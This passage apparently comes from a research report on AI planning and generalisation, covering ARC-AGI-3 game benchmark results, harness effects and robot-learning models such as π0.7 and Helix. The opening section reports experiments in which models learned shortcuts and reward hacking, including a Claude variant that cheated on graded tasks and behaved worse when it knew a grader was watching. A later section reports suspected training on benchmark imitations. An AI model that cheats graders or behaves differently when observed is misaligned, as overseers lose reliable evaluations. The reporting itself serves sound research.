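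Soubki and colleagues tested the formula on a small Qwen model that answered multiple-choice arithmetic questions. Each question came with a suggested answer, and training rewarded only correct answers. When the suggestions in training were right at least half the time, the model eventually followed almost every wrong suggestion in the test. It had learned a shortcut that earned rewards in training and applied it to questions where it led to wrong answers.

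Evidence is mixed on whether reward-seeking spreads in the same way. Højmark's team found that later versions of o3 sided more with the grader. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) applied their method to the open model Olmo 3 before and after reinforcement learning and found no such effect. The two models were trained differently, so both results may be right.

Cheating also seems to carry over only partly. Astral Codex Ten's *Mysteries Of AI Generalization* describes an experiment from August 2026 in which Richard Qi and colleagues at Anthropic trained a version of Claude on the most flawed graded tasks they could find. The model learned to cheat and also cheated on many other graded tasks. On alignment tests that didn't involve hacking or grading, it behaved no worse than the ordinary model, and it refused to help with a terrorist plot. That changed when the researchers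 told it it would be graded and put a grader in plain view.

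## Acting when nobody states the goal

In the transfer experiments, the agent always received a description of its task, even when the task was new to it. People often get less guidance. A new housekeeper whose employer says only "keep things running" has to find out what the employer cares about, how the boiler works and when the job is done. *ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026) describes a benchmark for a much simpler version of this problem, in which the agent plays unfamiliar games without instructions and has to discover the controls, the rules and what counts as winning. Every model that the foundation tested scored below 1% when the benchmark came out in March 2026, but by November one model had scored 100%.

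### Games without instructions

The ARC Prize Foundation, which Mike Knoop and the AI researcher François Chollet co-founded, made 135 games for the benchmark. It published 25 and kept 110 private for testing. Each game appears as a 64 × 64 grid of cells in up to 16 colours. On every turn the agent receives the current grid and then presses one of up to five keys, clicks a cell or, in some games, undoes a move. The grid does not change while the agent is deciding.

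The game cd82 shows a target image in the top left corner. One key rotates a container and another pours paint. To win, the player has to reproduce the target image by lining up the container and dipping it, but nobody tells the player any of this. The foundation's prompt to a language model includes the words "You are playing a game. Your goal is to win", with no hint of what winning involves.

The designers tried to make prior knowledge useless, beyond the basic ideas a player needs about objects, geometry, physics and things that act on purpose. The games contain no words, numbers or recognisable things such as flowers, and they avoid conventions such as green for "go". The designers also checked that the games differed from one another. They considered two games too similar if one program could solve both and was at most half as long as two separate solutions combined.

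The first level of every game is an easy tutorial, and later levels combine what the player has learned. In the public game ls20, random play wins the first level once in 355 attempts, so an agent may discover the aim by luck. Luck doesn't help much on later levels, because the designers required them to remain unsolved after up to a million random moves.

Ten members of the public tried each game, and the foundation kept only games that at least two of them finished. Its statement that humans can solve 100% of the games therefore doesn't mean that a typical person could solve them all.

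### Counting actions

The score for a level depends on how many actions the agent needed compared with a person who was also seeing the game for the first time:

$$\text{level score} = \left(\frac{\text{human actions}}{\text{agent actions}}\right)^2$$

If the person needed 10 actions, an agent that needs 20 scores 25%, and one that needs 100 scores 1%. Exploratory actions count as much as winning ones, so trying everything lowers the score, but thinking doesn't count against the agent. The foundation stops a run at about five times the human count, so the agent that needed 100 actions would never finish the level.

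According to The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans*, the human baseline at launch came from the second-best of ten players, and a level's score couldn't exceed 1. The April version of the foundation's paper is a little more lenient. It uses a mid-ranked player among those who finished the level and caps the ratio at 1.15 before squaring it, so a fast level can partly make up for a slow one.

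Later levels have more weight. In a game with five levels, the weights run from 1 to 5 and total 15. An agent that matches the human on the first four levels and fails the fifth scores 10/15, or 67%. An agent that finishes all five but takes twice as many actions as the human scores 25%. A model with a total score of 30% may therefore have solved far more than 30% of the games, but slowly.

### From below 1% to 100%

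In 2025, before the launch, the foundation ran a preview contest with three hidden games. The winning entry, from the company Tufa Labs, scored 12.58% with a small network that used reinforcement learning to predict which actions would change the picture. The entry then explored as widely as it could to try to find a winning combination of actions, which is closer to efficient trial and error than to planning.

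Language models scored poorly on the full benchmark at first and then improved very quickly. The table gives scores on the private games with two kinds of harness, the software that connects a model to the game. The *standard harness* keeps only the notes the model carries forward. The *provider adapter* also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations.

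| Model and date of its result in 2026 | Standard harness | Provider adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Best model at launch, March | 0.5% or less | – |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, July | 7.8% | – |
| Claude Opus 5, July | 30.2% | – |
| GPT-6 Astra, September | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| Gemini 4 Argon, October | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2, November | 81.2% | 97.7% (harness not stated) |
| GPT-6.2 Astra, November | 70.3% | 100% |

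The ARC Prize foundation's leaderboard, *Results*, confirms the 100% for GPT-6.2 but doesn't specify the harness. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026), a news report on the results the foundation released on 4 December, attributes that score to the provider adapter and gives the standard scores for the last three models in the table. The leaderboard's figures for GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 4 Argon also match their adapter scores, so it evidently lists the higher result where a model has two.

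Astra learned from as few moves as a person did, but it needed a great deal of computation. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that the run that scored 99.9% cost 18,817 dollars, or about 340 dollars for each of the 55 games. The human testers received 115–140 dollars for a session of about nine games, plus 5 dollars for each game they solved, or roughly 20 dollars a game.

### How the play changed

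In the spring, the foundation examined 160 runs by GPT-5.5, which scored 0.43%, and Claude Opus 4.7, which scored 0.18%. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* identifies three common failures. The models identified what an action did but didn't infer the general rule behind it. They mistook new games for familiar ones. When they won a level, they often failed to learn from it how the game worked.

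The Decoder's *Even the latest AI models make three systematic reasoning errors* describes two failures. In a paint game, Opus 4.7 had found the key that rotated the container and the key that poured the paint by its sixth step, but it never combined them to reproduce the target image. GPT-5.5 mistook ls20, a game about combinations of keys, for the arcade game Breakout and used its moves on a ball and paddle that didn't exist. These models had learned from a huge amount of text about games, which misled them here.

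ARC Prize reports that GPT-6 Astra turned each unfamiliar game into a compact symbolic model, with the mechanics written as logical rules, and invented its own shorthand for tracking the state and planning moves. In the paint game, for instance, a rule might give the side of the picture that receives paint at each rotation, so an agent can work out the right rotation before it pours anything.

This is planning with a world model, as in LeWorldModel. But LeWorldModel needs hours of training on recordings of a single task, while Astra builds its model during the game, from a few dozen observations at most in the early levels. Written reasoning isn't always a reliable account of how a model chose an action. Here the results support the account, because Astra used fewer actions than the median human tester on 96% of levels, which seems hard to do without predicting the effects of its actions.

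Some programmers have built the same procedure into their agents by hand. One agent on ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard* writes a simulation of the game in Python, checks it and plans with it. Its developer reports a score of 99.0% at a cost of 400 dollars. Another agent may use a real move to test a proposed rule only after showing that the rule reproduces everything the agent has already seen. Its reported score is 99.9%. These scores are for the public games, which the developers could study in advance, and ARC Prize itself released a program that gets 100% on those games by replaying human play. The scores are evidence that writing and testing a model is a good way to play this kind of game, but not that the agents could handle a new game.

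### How much the harness contributed

Astra's two scores differ by 37 percentage points, and The Next Web's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* attributes the difference to the harness, the software around the model. That is right in the sense that the model was the same for both scores. But a harness can help in very different ways, which have different implications for general planning.

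One way to help a model act without a stated goal is to supply a strategy. Researchers at Duke University wrote a harness after studying some of the public games. With it, Claude Opus 4.6's score rose from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game but stayed at 0% on another game. Much of the intelligence behind the first result came from the researchers, and it didn't carry over to the second game.

The provider adapter lets the model keep its earlier reasoning but supplies no strategy. OpenAI had complained that this was missing in the summer, when GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8%. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, the official harness discarded that model's reasoning after every action. OpenAI's *How two settings tripled our ARC-AGI-3 scores* reports the effect of turning on two settings in the company's own software, one to retain the reasoning and one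 to summarise old material. The foundation replied that it avoids company-specific settings to keep the comparison fair. It now publishes both scores.

Astra's results at different levels of reasoning effort suggest what the adapter does:

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

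Extra effort made almost no difference with the adapter. Without it, going from medium to maximum effort added 24 points and cut the cost from about $48,000 to $26,000, because the model needed fewer moves. A likely explanation is that a model without its earlier reasoning has to work out much of the game again on each turn, and more effort per turn partly makes up for this. A person who forgot everything between moves except a page of notes would also do worse, but we wouldn't usually conclude that they couldn't plan.

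The lower scores still matter because deciding what to write down is part of any long job. A planner that runs a household for a year will eventually have more history than it can keep in context. Astra could take notes in the standard harness, but its notes weren't good enough. Fable 5.2 did considerably better with the same harness, so note-taking seems to be a skill that varies between models rather than a fixed limit.

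More elaborate software doesn't always help, either. ARC Prize found that one of the three winning entries in its mid-year contest for open-source agents got its best score with all its extra components switched off.

### Whether developers trained for the format

The private games are new to the models but share a format with the 25 public games, which anyone has been able to play since March. A developer could generate thousands of imitations with the same grid, keys and levels, then train a model on them with reinforcement learning. Games suit this method well because a program can check whether the player has won. The foundation calls such training *domain-specific overfitting*. It leaves systems specially prepared for the benchmark off its official leaderboard, but it can't see what went into a company's training data.

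The foundation has reason to worry, because something similar seems to have happened with its earlier benchmarks, ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2. In those puzzles, the test-taker sees a few pairs of grids and must infer the rule that turns one grid into the other. When the foundation tested Google's Gemini 3, the prompt contained only numbers and didn't mention the benchmark. The model's reasoning still used the benchmark's standard colour for each number, which is very unlikely unless the model had been trained on a lot of ARC data.

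The suspicion about ARC-AGI-3 centres on Claude Opus 5, which quadrupled the previous best score within about two weeks. ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) credits the model with strong logical reasoning and notes that it finished five public games no model had beaten before. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* says that Anthropic hasn't explained the jump, that targeted data and reinforcement learning could have caused it, and that independent tests suggested narrower gains.

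Some odd patterns on the leaderboard fit this explanation. Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 scored almost the same on ARC-AGI-2, at 90.4% and 92.5%, but Opus 5 scored about four times as high as GPT-5.6 on the ARC-AGI-3 games. Thinking Machines' Inkling 2 Small solved 81.7% of the ARC-AGI-2 puzzles in November and scored 2.55% on ARC-AGI-3. If one general ability determined performance on both benchmarks, the scores should match more closely.

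There is another explanation for the same patterns. The older puzzles give the test-taker all the evidence at once, while the games require it to decide what evidence to collect. That may be a separate skill that models learn from varied practice as agents, even if that practice included no games like these. Nobody outside the companies can tell from the scores alone which explanation is right, and both could be partly true.

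Even if developers did train on imitations, the result would be worth something, because the model would have practised on many games and then learned new ones, with different rules and goals, in fewer moves than most people need. But this would be transfer within a familiar format, as in Xi and colleagues' tests on harder tasks, so it might not extend to other kinds of work.

Evidence from other formats is encouraging but less clear. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.6 Sol finished the video game Pokémon FireRed from the screen images alone, although the model may have read some of the many guides to that game. Faisal relays the foundation's view that this year's mathematical proofs by AI, including the proof of the Riemann hypothesis that Levent Alpöge produced with Claude, draw on the same abilities as the games: acquiring a goal, planning, remembering and exploring. Proving a famous conjecture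 is very different from playing a game on a grid of coloured cells, but it tests only the last three of those abilities, because the conjecture states exactly what has to be proved.

### A hidden goal is still a specified goal

Each ARC-AGI-3 game has a win condition that its designer wrote into the program. The agent doesn't see the condition, but it does see its current level, as OpenAI notes, so it knows at once when it has succeeded. In reinforcement learning terms, the environment has a precise reward function that rarely gives a reward, and the agent has to work out what triggers it.

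Astra found its goal by experiment, which is an advance on agents that receive each goal as an input. This is the best evidence so far that a planner can work when nobody states its goal.

However, the games make finding the goal much easier than it usually is. The agent knows that there is a goal and that it is the same for every player. The tutorial level gives it an early example of success, and the later levels mostly require harder versions of the same thing. The agent eventually finds out for certain whether each guess about the goal is right, and many wrong guesses use up only a few moves.

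A housekeeper has none of these advantages. The employer may not have decided how tidy the house should be, and may disagree with the rest of the family about it. There is no score to show how well the house is running. Testing some guesses can also do lasting harm. If the housekeeper throws out a box of old letters to see whether anyone minds, the family can't get them back.

The foundation's paper lists *goal-setting* among the abilities it tests, and defines it as identifying "interesting or desirable future states without explicit instructions". The agent is supposed to draw on its own drives as well as on clues in the game. In practice, only one kind of end state counts, and an agent that pursued a different one it found more interesting would score nothing. The games therefore test whether an agent can infer somebody else's goal, not whether it can choose a worthwhile one. In its report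 on Astra, ARC Prize acknowledges that the mechanics and goals are deterministic and closed-ended, and doesn't treat the result as proof of AGI.

### Work without a level counter

Software maintenance is somewhat closer to the housekeeper's job. A program can test whether a code change works, but a project's maintainers reject many changes that work. A change may be too long, ignore the project's conventions or make the code harder to modify later. Maintainers rarely write all these standards down, so a newcomer has to infer the rest from the existing code.

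The coding company Cognition released FrontierCode 2.0 in October 2026 to measure this. It grades an AI-written change on whether a maintainer would merge it into the project. In Anthropic's November comparison, Claude Fable 5.2 came first with 49.1%. The same model scored 97.7% on ARC-AGI-3 that month. The two percentages measure different things, so the size of the gap means little, but FrontierCode leaves much more room for improvement. Some of the difference may come from the difficulty of the coding tasks rather than from unstated standards.

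Even here, the agent is given the problem to solve, and only the standard of acceptable work is partly unstated. The same is true of the office-work tests OpenAI used for GPT-6.2 Astra, summarised in IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work*. One of them, Harvey LAB-AA, gives the model a detailed brief for a legal task. The model has to find the relevant facts in several documents and meet every requirement. On the main measure, a serious factual error, such as an invented citation, reduces the score to zero. OpenAI says that Astra passed more than twice as often as Fable 5.2. The work is difficult and useful, but a more detailed brief leaves the model less to discover about what the client wants.

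Another of these tests, AA-AnalystAgent, requires more judgement about what matters. In one assignment, the model has to calculate what California's Medicaid programme spent on medical transport and decide which figures in the programme's expenditure reports to use. Astra answered 62.5% of the questions correctly on all five of its attempts. It answered each of the remaining questions correctly at most four times, so its overall accuracy was between 62.5% and 92.5%. The lower figure is more relevant for a planner that works unsupervised, because a person who relies on the answer gets only one attempt and doesn't know whether it was a good one. However, the model is still given each question, and each question has a correct answer.

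Designing a test that goes further is hard because an evaluator needs some standard of success to produce a score. If the standard is a program or a list of criteria, the test has a hidden specification, as the games do. If it is somebody's opinion of the finished work, the score depends on who judges the work and how long they wait before judging it.

Letting an agent run something real avoids part of this problem, because the results provide some of the evaluation. In December 2026, Faisal's outlet, Paktechstan, reported that AI agents had run 15 real businesses for 77 hours and that every one of them lost money. The losses aren't strong evidence that the agents planned badly, because three days is too short to judge most businesses, which often spend money well before they earn it. A business is also one of the easier open-ended assignments to score, because even if the owner doesn't say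 what to sell or to whom, the accounts will eventually show whether the agent chose well.

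## What robots have learned, and whether it carries over to open-ended agents

Robots can now do some of the chores a household planner would have to arrange, such as folding towels, making beds and loading kitchen appliances. A few sort parts on car production lines. But many of these robots learned mainly by copying people, so their success isn't straightforward evidence about reinforcement learning. We also need to know where each robot gets its goal and how much it plans before it moves.

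### A reward for walking

Robots that learn to walk by reinforcement learning usually practise in a simulator, where thousands of copies can fall over without damage. The programmer writes the reward as a weighted sum of terms. The table shows the default terms in legged_gym, the training code that Nikita Rudin and colleagues released in 2021. They used this approach to teach a four-legged robot to walk on flat ground in under four minutes.

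| What the term measures | Weight |
|---|---|
| Match to the commanded velocity, $e^{-\text{squared error}/0.25}$ | +1 |
| Match to the commanded turning rate, by the same formula | +0.5 |
| Time a foot spent in the air, minus half a second, counted when it lands | +1 |
| Squared vertical speed of the body | −2 |
| Squared speed of rolling and pitching | −0.05 |
| Each contact between a thigh or shin and something else | −1 |
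| Squared change in the motor commands since the last step | −0.01 |
| Squared joint torques | −0.00001 |
| Squared joint accelerations | −0.00000025 |

Suppose the command is to walk forwards at 1 metre per second without turning. A robot that obeys exactly earns 1 + 0.5 = 1.5 per step from the first two terms. At half the speed, the squared error is 0.25, so the first term falls to $e^{-1}$, or 0.37, and the two terms total 0.87. A robot that stands still gets 0.02 for its speed and 0.5 for not turning, which is about a third of the maximum.

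The other terms describe how to walk. A foot that lands after 0.3 seconds in the air lowers the reward by 0.2, and one that lands after 0.7 seconds raises it by 0.2, which favours long steps over shuffling. The code also sets any negative total to zero. Otherwise, a robot that was walking badly could get more reward by falling over and ending the run, like the agent in Irpan's story that learned to go out of bounds.

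The programmer decides what counts as good walking, and the operator sets the speed and direction. The trained network turns the latest measurements into joint movements many times a second, without searching through possible futures or deciding where the robot should go.

Designers can avoid some of this work by rewarding a robot for moving like a person. The American robotics company Figure did this for a controller called System 0. According to Figure's *Introducing Helix 02*, the controller learned from more than 1,000 hours of human motion and from reinforcement learning in simulation, and replaced 109,504 lines of hand-written code. BFM-Zero also used recordings of people, along with hand-written penalties.

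### Copying demonstrations

A reward for folding a shirt is much harder to write, so most developers instead have people operate the robot by remote control and train a network to copy them. A *vision-language-action model* (VLA) starts as a model trained on images and text, then learns from these demonstrations to output movements.

The company Physical Intelligence built a VLA with about 5 billion parameters. As Ai, Amin and colleagues, in *π0.7*, describe it, training maximises

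$$\mathbb{E}\big[\log \pi(a_{t:t+H} \mid o_{t-T:t},\, C_t)\big].$$

Here $o_{t-T:t}$ is what the robot has recently observed, $a_{t:t+H}$ is the next short stretch of actions in the recording, and $C_t$ is the prompt. The formula includes no reward, and the model learns to make the recorded actions likely, given the prompt. On most of the company's robots, the model predicts 50 actions at a time, or one second of movement, and the robot carries out 15 or 25 of them before the model predicts again.

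The prompt gives the goal as an instruction, such as "clean the kitchen". A second model can break this into steps, such as "open the fridge door". A third model, adapted from an image generator, can then draw what the robot's cameras should see a few seconds later. It draws a new picture every four seconds, or sooner if the step changes, and the VLA moves the robot towards the pictured scene.

This solves one problem with latent planners such as LeWorldModel, which need a person to supply a goal image. But π0.7 follows a single list of steps and a single picture at each moment. It divides a task into parts without comparing different ways of doing it, while LeWorldModel compares hundreds of possible action sequences.

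### Predicting a video and acting it out

A third group of robots learns from video prediction. A model trained on many videos may be able to predict how a towel falls or a drawer slides, even if it was never trained on the robot's motor commands. In February 2026, Seonghyeon Ye and colleagues at Nvidia described DreamZero, a *world-action model* with 14 billion parameters. They started with a video generator and trained it to predict the robot's next camera images and the matching actions together. In tests on real robots, it generalised to new tasks and environments more than twice as well as leading VLAs.

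DreamZero also gets its goal from a written instruction. It predicts one future and acts it out, without comparing alternatives. Cosmos Policy, published a month earlier by Moo Jin Kim and colleagues, comes closer to planning in the usual sense. It can propose several sequences of actions, predict the result and value of each, and pick the best. To learn those values, it needs recordings with rewards that show which attempts succeeded.

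### Practice on real robots

A robot that only copies people learns little about its own mistakes. In *π\*0.6*, Physical Intelligence (2025) studied how a vision-language-action (VLA) model could improve through reinforcement learning on the job. The company's method, Recap, combines demonstrations, the robot's own attempts, and corrections from people who take over when the robot goes wrong.

The reward is much simpler than the one for walking. The robot loses 1 point at every step until the attempt ends, plus a large penalty if it fails. A second network learns to predict the total reward still to come from any point in an attempt. In a successful attempt, that total is minus the number of steps left. Suppose the network predicts that a shirt will take 400 more steps, and 50 steps later it predicts 300. The robot has used 50 steps to make 100 steps of progress, so those actions have an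 advantage of +50.

Recap labels actions as good or bad according to their advantage, and trains the VLA to predict actions with the label as part of its input. The program always sets the label to good when the robot is running, so the model can learn from bad attempts without favoring them.

On some of the hardest tasks, Recap more than doubled the number of jobs robots finished per hour and roughly halved their failure rate. The robots assembled boxes, folded laundry in real homes and made espresso with a professional machine. This is good evidence that reinforcement learning works outside simulators, even with cloth and liquids.

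A person only had to mark each attempt at folding a shirt as a success or failure, so nobody needed to write a formula for a well-folded shirt. This resembles Byrnes's example of a person who presses a reward button after seeing the results. Marking attempts this way works well for a shirt because the result is visible within minutes.

But each specialist practised the job it was tested on. Physical Intelligence (2026) notes that Recap and earlier methods relied on large-scale data collection, and describes a newer method for the most precise part of a job, such as aligning a screwdriver with a tiny screw. In both cases, reinforcement learning makes the robot faster or more dependable at a task somebody has already chosen.

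### One model for many chores

Ai and colleagues trained π0.7 partly on recordings of π\*0.6 practising. They also used demonstrations, failed attempts, videos of people and material from the web. Each robot recording could carry labels for its speed, its quality on a scale from 1 to 5, and any mistakes, so the model could learn from poor attempts without repeating them when asked to do a task.

The single model matched the π\*0.6 specialists on the espresso, laundry and box tasks, and finished more boxes and more of the difficult laundry per hour. Results fell on all these tasks when the team left recordings of robots acting on their own out of the training data. Those recordings included ordinary test runs as well as reinforcement learning, so we can't tell how much each contributed. Even so, a general model can evidently learn skills just by copying specialists trained with reinforcement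 learning.

The most surprising result involved a robot with two large industrial UR5e arms. The training data contained no laundry folding on this robot, and the shirt-folding examples came mostly from a much smaller one, whose operators tilted the gripper to pin the cloth to the table. π0.7 instead approached the cloth from directly above, which suited the larger arms better.

To judge how hard this was, the team asked ten expert operators, who averaged 375 hours of experience operating robots, to fold shirts with the UR5e by remote control. Neither the operators nor π0.7 had folded shirts with this robot before. The operators succeeded 80.6% of the time and π0.7 succeeded 80% of the time. Because the operators were steering an awkward machine, the result doesn't mean that π0.7 folds shirts as well as a person does by hand.

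Physical Intelligence's *π0.7* (2026) describes a robot model that did worse on a new task when nobody told it the steps. When asked to load a sweet potato into an air fryer, the robot completed only part of the task after a few false starts. It did much better when a person talked it through the steps, from opening the air fryer to closing it again.

The team then used the coach's instructions to train the model that writes the steps. On five tasks, this autonomous version performed about as well as the coached one, without any new recordings of movements. The robot could therefore already make the necessary movements but lacked a plan, which a person first provided.

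π0.7 could also follow instructions that contradicted its habits. Its data showed food going from the fridge to the microwave, and never the other way. When the team asked for the reverse, the generated pictures were essential, presumably because an image generator trained on the web can depict food in a fridge whether or not a robot has ever put it there. PLDM's escape from a pursuer was a similar success, but it required researchers to reverse a cost by hand, and π0.7 needed only a sentence.

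### Thirty unfamiliar homes

Figure tested whether chores learned in some homes would work in others. In September 2026, it took robots running a model called Helix 2.5 to 30 homes in the San Francisco Bay Area. Infobae's *Crean un robot humanoide que dobla perfecto toallas, hace la cama* (2026) reports the rules, which Figure fixed in advance:

- To tidy a living room, the robot had to put 13 to 15 scattered toys in a basket, with at most a minute for each toy.
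- To fold towels, it had to bring the four corners of each towel within an inch of one another, in at most three minutes.
- To make a bed, it had to move the pillows and both corners of the duvet to the top third of the bed and leave the cover smooth.

A partly finished job counted as a failure, as did any job in which a person stepped in for safety. The robots had learned the three chores elsewhere, and the toys, towels and bedding in the test were new to them. For each chore, Figure used one fixed version of the model in all the homes.

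The company trained two models on the same chore data to measure the benefit of Index, its large collection of recordings of people doing everyday things. One model started from random weights and succeeded 9% of the time. The other was first trained on Index and succeeded 56% of the time. Леви, in *Подход Figure строится на предварительном обучении*, a column in the Russian newspaper Kommersant, gives the second result as 237 successes in 420 attempts.

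The design is strong because the two models differed only in their pretraining, and the gap between their results is far too large to be chance. The result shows that watching people can help a robot perform familiar chores in unfamiliar places, but not whether the robot could do a fourth chore.

A 56% success rate at tidying a room can require a robot's individual movements to be much more reliable. If the robot has to pick up 14 toys and any miss spoils the attempt, it needs a success rate of about 96% per toy to finish the room 56% of the time. But someone who wants a tidy house every evening would still find the job unfinished almost half the time. Figure itself cautions that general humanoid robotics hasn't been solved, according to Market Business News' *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials*.

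In a separate experiment, Figure trained four models on increasing amounts of Index data, up to eight times the smallest amount. It used the smaller runs to forecast the largest model's action-prediction error, and the forecast was accurate to four decimal places. Such forecasts make it easier to decide how much data to collect. But more accurate predictions don't always lead to better choices, as Lambert's work on objective mismatch showed, so we can't use the same curve to predict how many beds the next model will make.

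### Sorting parts at Mercedes-Benz

Gemini Robotics 2.5, which Google DeepMind presented in November 2026, uses one model to reason about the task and track its progress, and another to control the arms and hands. Infobae's *Robots de Google hacen más de 200 tareas* (2026) describes a trial on working production lines at Mercedes-Benz factories in Hungary and Germany. Humanoid robots took loose parts from bins and arranged them on trays in the order each vehicle needed. They succeeded 96% of the time.

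Infobae doesn't say whether the 96% counts parts or whole trays. At 96% per part, a robot would fill a 15-part tray without a mistake only 54% of the time. Either way, the robots had a few weeks of additional training beforehand, and the vehicle determined the order of the parts. The reasoning model had to notice and correct deviations, but it didn't have to work out what the factory wanted.

In the company's laboratory tests on more than 200 tasks, Gemini Robotics 2.5 succeeded 30–100% more often than its predecessor. With five-fingered hands, the predecessor scored, for example, 40% for closing a ziplock bag and 32% for using a dustpan, according to Humanoid Guide's *Google DeepMind demonstrates Gemini Robotics 2 humanoid control*. The gains are relative, so a 30% gain on a score of 40% would give 52%, and a 100% gain would give 80%.

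Carolina Parada, who leads robotics at Google DeepMind, says developers have to choose between the highest accuracy in specific situations and the ability to do many things, according to UA.News' *Google DeepMind unveils new AI version for robots*. The factory robots are examples of the first option. A household planner would need to do many things with the same accuracy.

### How new the new tasks were

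The research organisation Epoch AI warns that most demonstrations show robots given further training for specific tasks in specific settings, and cautions against assuming transfer unless a test shows it. The main tests of transfer each changed something different. Helix 2.5 was tested on familiar chores in new homes with new objects. π0.7 did a familiar chore, folding shirts, on a new robot body, the UR5e. Using the air fryer was a new chore, and the robot needed help with it.

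The length of a task mattered as well as its novelty. π0.7 could do several short tasks for which the team had collected no data, such as pressing the plunger of a French press, scooping rice into a cooker and wiping a pair of headphones. Unlike the air fryer task, these didn't require the robot to decide on a series of steps.

Even the air fryer wasn't completely new. After a long search, Physical Intelligence found two recordings of a robot closing one, and some related material in a public dataset. The model may also have been trained on web text about air fryers. Ai and colleagues admit that they can't cleanly separate seen tasks from unseen ones in such a large collection. They report success rates often above 90% for tasks in the training data, and between 60% and 80% for those they consider unseen.

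They argue that recombining familiar skills is what generalisation means, whether or not the parts are new. In an experiment that supports this, they trained one model without the most varied 20% of their robot data and another without a random 20%. Both had the same amount of data, but the first did much worse on the short unseen tasks. If the model had just been retrieving a close match for each test, removing a random 20% should sometimes have hurt as much.

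π0.7 could carry out unfamiliar combinations of movements, but a coach supplied the longest ones. This matters for planning because a person who can follow any single instruction from a recipe may still be unable to write one.

### What is different about software

Much of what robots learn is about physical contact. A robot that grips a cup a centimetre too low may drop it, depending on friction, weight and the shape of the handle. This knowledge is of no use to a software agent that writes reports, which can normally rely on a button to work when it clicks it.

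Practice is also slower for robots. A programmer can copy a software environment a thousand times and restore it in seconds, but somebody has to crumple the shirts again before a robot can refold them. One way around this is to train robots on video of people. According to Леви, Figure's contributors add about 35 minutes of video to Index every second, or roughly 50,000 hours a day. But those recordings show only what people did, so a robot can't learn from them what would have happened if it had done something else.

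The robots' tasks are short. π0.7's air-fryer tasks took up to five minutes, and *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots* (Parada, 2026) describes tasks that last several minutes and involve hundreds of decisions. Most of the tasks also end in a result that a camera can see, such as a made bed. Software agents may work for days towards goals that nobody has described well, and must keep track of what they have already tried. The robot tests place little demand on these abilities, which matter most for such agents, and most of what makes the tests difficult hardly matters for software.

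Some lessons may still apply to both robots and software agents. Helix 2.5 stepped back to reposition itself and walked round a bed to straighten a badly placed cover, and any long plan needs this sort of correction. Robots also make mistakes that nobody can undo. Google DeepMind tests whether its robot planner can predict that a task is impossible and whether it asks a person for help when uncertain. A software agent with access to somebody's bank account needs the same judgement, but nobody has shown that training this judgement in robots improves it in software agents.

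### Language models that plan for robots

There is much more evidence of transfer from language models to robots. In 2022, Michael Ahn and colleagues at Google described SayCan, which gave a language model a list of skills that a robot already had. The model estimated how useful each skill would be as the next step, while values learned by reinforcement learning estimated how likely the skill was to work from the robot's present position. The program multiplied the two and chose the highest result:

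$$\text{score} = p(\text{useful} \mid \text{instruction}) \times p(\text{succeeds} \mid \text{state}).$$

Suppose somebody has spilled a drink. The language model might give "find a vacuum cleaner" 0.6 and "find a sponge" 0.3. If there is no vacuum cleaner in the room and a sponge is on the counter, the chances of success might be 0.05 for the vacuum cleaner and 0.9 for the sponge. Multiplying the two numbers for each option gives 0.03 for the vacuum cleaner and 0.27 for the sponge, so the robot looks for the sponge. In a mock kitchen, SayCan chose a suitable plan for 84% of 101 instructions and carried it out for 74% of them.

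In SayCan, the general part of the planning came from a language model trained on text. Reinforcement learning contributed an estimate of whether the robot could carry out each skill at that moment. The language model's suggestions covered anything that people write about, but the system could only choose among skills that the robot's developers had trained.

Later systems give the language model more to do. Google DeepMind (March 2025) reported that a version of Gemini 2.0 adapted for physical reasoning could control a robot by writing code, with two to three times the success rate of the ordinary version. The ordinary version's general knowledge was therefore enough for some success, but training on physical problems made a large difference.

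By September, the company's planner could also search the web before giving the movement model an instruction for each step, as in an example about sorting waste (Google DeepMind, 2025). A request to sort waste correctly doesn't specify what "correctly" means, and the rules vary from town to town, so a planner that finds the local rules fills in part of the goal itself. Searching works here because the council has published its rules, but it wouldn't show what a particular family wants done with its old letters.

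Progress in general models can also help robots in less visible ways. Infobae reports that Gemini 4 Argon, the language model that also did well on ARC-AGI-3, created thousands of simulated trials for Gemini Robotics 2.5 from recordings of real scenes. UA.News reports that in tests with prompts designed to make a robot do something dangerous, the system was safe 98.8% of the time with Argon as its reasoning model, compared with 73.5% for the company's previous planner.

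### From games and robots to other work

Agents trained in games have had some success in games they hadn't played. In 2024, Google DeepMind trained its SIMA agent to follow instructions in several commercial video games, using only the screen and keyboard and mouse controls. On average, an agent trained on all the games but one did nearly as well in the missing game as an agent trained specifically on it. But the instructions were for tasks that take about ten seconds, such as climbing a ladder, and a new video game is more like the training games than office work is.

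In 2025, Yunfei Xie and colleagues reported a more distant kind of transfer. They used reinforcement learning to train a 7-billion-parameter vision-language model on simple games such as Snake, and it then did better on mathematics questions with pictures, although the training had included no mathematics. The model belonged to the Qwen family, and Shao's team had improved another Qwen model's mathematics with random rewards. The game training may therefore have brought out an ability the model already had.

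Most of the available evidence suggests that training a model on robot data doesn't make it better at other things. We would expect it to if acting in the physical world taught general lessons about planning. In 2023, Danny Driess and colleagues at Google trained language models of different sizes on a mixture that included robot tasks. The smallest, with 12 billion parameters, lost 87.3% of its performance at generating language, and the largest, with 562 billion, lost 3.9%. A large enough model could learn about robots without forgetting much, but robot tasks didn't make it better at language.

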